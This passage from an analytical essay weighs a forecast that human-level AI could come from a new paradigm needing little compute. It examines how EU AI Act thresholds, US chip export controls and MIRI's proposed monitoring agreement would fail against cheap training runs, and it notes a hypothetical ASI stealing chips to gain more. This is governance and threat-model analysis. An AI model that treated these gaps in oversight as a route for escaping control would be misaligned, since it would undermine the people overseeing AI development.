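But the measurements mainly concern work on LLMs, where an AI can often tell from a test score whether a change has helped. A new paradigm might score worse than LLMs for years before it overtook them. An AI that judged ideas by their immediate results would probably reject it, and so would many people. Genewein and colleagues say the difficulty of evaluating general intelligence may be a bottleneck for AI that improves AI, but they think systems short of AGI may still speed up the search for a new paradigm.

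Automated researchers could test many more ideas if they were looking for a training method that needs little compute. Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers must wait for experiments, which tend to get larger as research advances. But if a full training run took only 2 × 10²² FLOP, the 10²⁶ FLOP now used to train a typical frontier model would be enough for 5,000 such runs.

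If AI sped up the search for a new paradigm 1.7-fold from the start, Byrnes's 5 to 25 years would shrink to roughly 3 to 15. But AI is also speeding up work on LLMs, probably by more, because companies mostly apply it there. Faster research therefore brings both routes to human-level AI forward without making the low-compute paradigm more likely to arrive first.

Byrnes also replies that he wouldn't much care if LLMs found the new low-compute paradigm by themselves, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards. That may be a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive. If LLMs could do the research alone, they might find the paradigm much sooner than he expects. And if those LLMs already matched people at nearly all intellectual work, human-level AI would have arrived before the new paradigm did.

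### Is Byrnes right that LLMs will fall short?

Byrnes's forecast depends on his belief that LLMs will never reach AGI. If he is right, the date of AGI depends on when somebody finds another paradigm that can reach it. Otherwise, LLMs may well reach it first.

Byrnes's main reason is that people can keep building on earlier ideas for generations without being given new training data. Most of an LLM's knowledge is stored in parameters that stay fixed after training. Developers could train the model further on its own conclusions, but Byrnes expects that this would add its mistakes to the parameters along with its discoveries, and eventually make the model worse.

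LLMs achieved a lot in 2026 that sceptics had not expected. Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that no LLM had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field. Genewein and colleagues list several results that contradict this. AI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. It also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Bouchard also claimed that AI cannot adapt to anything unfamiliar without huge amounts of data, which is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

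These results weaken Byrnes's argument less. Finding a proof can require great originality, but it is a single project with a definite end, and mathematicians had already stated the problem. Nobody has left a group of LLMs alone for years to see whether they would develop a new science. LLMs also still appear to struggle with less well-defined work, since none of the six models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

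Still, his premise looks less likely than it did in 2025. He granted that LLMs could be a helpful tool, but they now do a substantial share of the research at leading companies. Researchers are also trying to remove the weakness he emphasises. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the standard recipe for LLMs is not enough for AGI, and say that many groups are working on continual learning and better memory. They regard such additions as an evolution of the current paradigm rather than a new one. If one of these additions works, LLMs could reach AGI without anyone discovering the brain's method.

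### Adding a cheap paradigm to a forecast

Genewein and colleagues warn against ignoring paradigm shifts just because they are hard to forecast. Of the routes they discuss from AGI to superintelligence, only continued scaling has a historical record that forecasters can fit a trend to. Forecasts of AGI have a similar problem, because anyone who relies on LLM trends alone is in effect assuming that nobody will discover a better method.

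A forecaster can correct this by treating the cheap paradigm as an extra chance of early arrival. Let A be the probability that existing methods produce human-level AI by a certain date, and B the probability that somebody has discovered a cheap paradigm and made it work by then. If the two are independent, the cheap paradigm adds

B × (1 − A)

to the total. If its compute date has already passed, B depends mainly on the discovery rate, h, which is the chance of success in any one year. Over n years,

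B = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

The table shows how many percentage points the low-compute paradigm adds to the chance of human-level AI within ten years. The discovery rates and the values of A are only examples.

| Discovery rate | Added if A is 20% | Added if A is 50% | Added if A is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 8 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| 3% a year | 21 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| 10% a year | 52 points | 33 points | 7 points |

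The same discovery would change the forecast of someone who doubts LLMs far more than that of someone who expects them to succeed soon. For Byrnes, A is close to zero, so nearly all of his forecast comes from B. For Lifland and colleagues, even a high discovery rate would add little beyond the next few years.

The discovery rate is hard to estimate. Byrnes gives no single best guess, but a constant rate of 4.5 percent a year would give an even chance of discovery within 15 years, the middle of his range. It would also give a 21 percent chance within the first five years, which is probably more than he believes, so a rate that starts low and rises fits his view better.

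Another rough estimate uses only the record of failure. If a search has failed for n years and nothing else is known about it, a formula called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1)

If we count from 2014, when $1 million would have bought enough compute, the search has failed for 12 years, and the rule gives a 43 percent chance of success in the next ten, or about 5.5 percent a year. If we count from 1956, when AI became a recognised field, the rule gives a 12 percent chance over the same period, or about 1.3 percent a year.

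The rule treats every possible discovery rate as equally likely at the outset, which probably makes both answers too high for a method that may not exist. But it doesn't account for the growing number of researchers or the help they now get from AI.

The formula for combining A and B also needs care because the two are not really independent. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts to come mainly when researchers can no longer improve the existing approach. If LLMs stopped improving, more people and money would go into alternatives, and researchers would probably discover new paradigms at a higher rate. A forecaster should therefore use a higher discovery rate if LLMs stall than if they keep improving.

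## Would limits on computing power still work?

A paradigm that needs far less compute would also cause problems for governments, because many existing and proposed rules use computing power to identify the AI systems that need attention. This approach suits LLMs because a frontier training run takes thousands of advanced chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies.

### Current rules and proposals

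The European Union's AI Act has its strictest requirements for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (official text, AI Act Service Desk), the EU presumes that a model has the abilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

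Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP is 1/500 of that threshold. It is also below 10²³ FLOP, the level at which a model that can generate language starts to count as general-purpose, according to a compliance briefing by Tech Jacks Solutions.

However, the Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Act could therefore cover an ASI that needs little compute, but officials would first have to find out that it existed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company above the threshold can also argue that its model's abilities pose no such risk.

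The European Commission can change its compute threshold as algorithms improve. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update, partly because tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising the threshold would address this, but covering models from a paradigm that needs far less compute would require a much lower one.

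The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, largely to hold back AI development in China. Such controls can make it hard to assemble 100,000 chips, but they are much less likely to stop someone from getting ten, or from renting $13,000 worth of computing time.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed proposal for monitoring data centres. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

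To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access, though Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking.

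| Rule or proposal | Limit | Byrnes's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 500 times below |
| MIRI: ban on training | 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 times below |
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 5 times below |
| MIRI: approval and monitoring | 10²² FLOP | 2 times above |
| MIRI: chips outside monitored sites | 16 H100s | Ten H100s, so within the limit |

Under MIRI's agreement, Byrnes's training run would legally need approval, but its developers could do it on unmonitored hardware. At full 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but 15 days to reach 2 × 10²². The hardware limit would therefore seriously hinder training an LLM in secret but hardly hinder Byrnes's paradigm.

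### How many people could train an ASI?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of actors worldwide could train an ASI from scratch once somebody had developed the new paradigm and the method was known. He thinks that knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally, and that ten H100s are nearly impossible to track. Far fewer actors may be able to invent the method than to copy it.

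*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* predicts that compute limits will stay relevant, because training an AGI would probably take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best gaming card can supply. An RTX 4090 running for a year at full 16-bit speed would perform about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 1,000 times that is 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI's agreement would ban a training run of that size. Finishing it in a year would take about 170 H100s, ten times the number the agreement allows outside monitored sites. But the run would use only half as much compute as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. So even if the essay is right, compute limits might have to be stricter than the EU's to cover the first AGI.

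The essay's author is much less confident that *running* an AGI will take a lot of compute. A finished system might run on a gaming graphics card even if training it took a data centre. If the developer published its parameters or somebody stole them, limits on training would no longer stop others from using it.

### Who would get there first?

When training becomes cheaper, more people can afford to build a model of a given quality. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect. Training a network to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. There is also a performance effect, in which the same money buys a better model. The largest developers can therefore build more capable models while everyone else catches up to their earlier ones.

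Pilz and colleagues conclude that the companies with the most compute will usually discover dangerous abilities first. Governments can supervise those companies and use the time before the abilities spread to prepare defences. For example, a leading company could use its model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had a model good enough to exploit them.

With LLMs, that period could last years. If costs fall 4.5-fold a year, as the estimates by Genewein and colleagues imply, the price of matching a $67 million run of 10²⁶ FLOP will drop below $10,000 in about six years. In Byrnes's scenario the first run costs only about $13,000, so others could repeat it as soon as they learned the method.

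The performance effect also benefits only developers who know about the improvement. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone does, then point out that large companies increasingly keep their discoveries secret. A small team could also keep a new paradigm secret, and then the largest companies would get no benefit from their extra chips. If they learned the method, and it kept improving with more compute, they could quickly overtake the team that invented it.

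Having a better model does not always provide protection, though. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. Some narrow systems already need so little compute that thresholds designed for LLMs would miss them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

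### Would limits on compute slow the research?

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so limits might delay a new paradigm even if they could not stop anyone from using it later. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how well this would have worked for LLMs. Barnett, who also helped write MIRI's draft agreement, listed 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimated how much compute went into the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

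Either a limit of eight H100s or a limit on total FLOP equal to what GPT-2 took to train would have ruled out only about half of the 36 improvements. The experiments that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the improvements took almost no FLOP, although some of these needed many chips at once. One, a way to divide a model's training among chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

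Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the same of US export controls, because rival countries probably already have enough chips for this kind of research.

The study covers only published experiments, so finding these improvements took more compute in total than it counts. It also weights every improvement equally, regardless of how much compute each one saved. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully. The compute used in such experiments has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take around 10²⁴ FLOP to find, and limits at that level might slow progress more.

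Strict limits could also backfire. Barnett thinks they might push researchers toward methods that need less compute, and those methods would make the limits ineffective. Byrnes has a similar worry about campaigns against LLMs. He says researchers trying to replace LLMs often present their work as safer or easier to control, so they can turn opposition to LLMs into support for the research he considers most dangerous.

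*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason to think that limits on training would work better than Barnett's results suggest. People can invent a method on a small computer and still need a large one to get much out of it. Forethought relies on early figures from Gundlach and colleagues, who later revised them downwards. In the early figures, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but only 155 times more efficient for a developer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout.

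Those totals are equivalent to about 3.5-fold and 1.9-fold progress a year. The difference matters for MIRI's agreement because Scher and colleagues justify their restrictions on research partly by assuming threefold progress a year. At that rate, an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP could match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs after about four years, compared with about seven years at 1.9-fold. Forethought concludes that a firm limit on training would work for longer than MIRI expects, and that there is less need to restrict research.

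The same reasoning counts against letting training runs grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's example is AI 2040, which proposes this approach and would increase the largest runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Larger computers make a method such as the transformer easier to discover, because even a badly built version would clearly beat the older design.

Forethought's argument is about methods that need large amounts of compute, but the paradigm Byrnes expects is assumed to work at 2 × 10²² FLOP. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore leave its developers with 50 times the compute they needed.

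### Restricting research as well as hardware

Scher and colleagues accept that their limits on training would no longer work if an alternative to deep learning succeeded, because they think it would probably need far less compute. This is one of their reasons for also restricting research. Their agreement would prohibit work that advances AI towards ASI or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would allow specialised applications such as self-driving cars.

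By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to research on new AI algorithms. Under a proposed ban on such research, governments would interview those people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on a permitted list, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

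These restrictions would be hard to enforce against a paradigm that needs little compute. The list of permitted methods helps only with training runs that inspectors can see. The restrictions would begin with machine learning and might later cover other paradigms that seemed likely to lead to ASI. But Byrnes expects the next paradigm to seem unimportant until two years or less before ASI, so governments might extend the restrictions too late. The people working on it might also include neuroscientists whom nobody had thought to interview.

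Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate small experiments and the free publication of results that the idea is not worth discussing. He notes that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions were later found unconstitutional. Scher and colleagues point to existing limits on publishing nuclear research. However, a nuclear weapon also requires rare materials that governments can guard, whereas anyone with a suitable computer could use a published algorithm.

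Restricting research would also harm science. Scher and colleagues say that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and that their agreement would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. They hope to limit the harm to other fields, but expect that the restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad. They also acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers, but argue that an ASI controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight.

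Neither the United States nor China was willing to accept such an agreement when Scher and colleagues drafted it. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all of them, and think it would be wrong to try. If Byrnes is right, that problem would arise as soon as the new method became known.

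### Which measures depend on expensive training?

Training thresholds, chip export controls and data-centre inspections work best if dangerous systems take a lot of compute to train. If they don't, controlling large data centres could still limit how widely someone could use an ASI. By the earlier estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, ten H100s could run about 100 copies, but a million copies would take about 100,000 chips. Governments could restrict who rented those chips and help protect them from hackers. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, because an ASI that stole a few chips could use them to try to get more.

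Rules based on what a system can do could still apply to one trained with little compute. The EU's power to classify a model by its abilities is one example. Legal liability for harm is another, and Byrnes thinks it might help slightly. But tests of ability could be unreliable for an AI that keeps learning, because it might fail a test and work out the answer later. The power to block a release would also come too late if, as Byrnes expects, ASI arrives while its developers are still experimenting.

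Defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons are useful however much compute an attacker needs. Good security at AI companies is too, because it can keep a new method or a trained model from spreading. Byrnes prioritises research on how to make brain-like AGI safe and how to test it in isolation. He thinks researchers must do this work before the new paradigm looks important, because there may be very little time afterwards.
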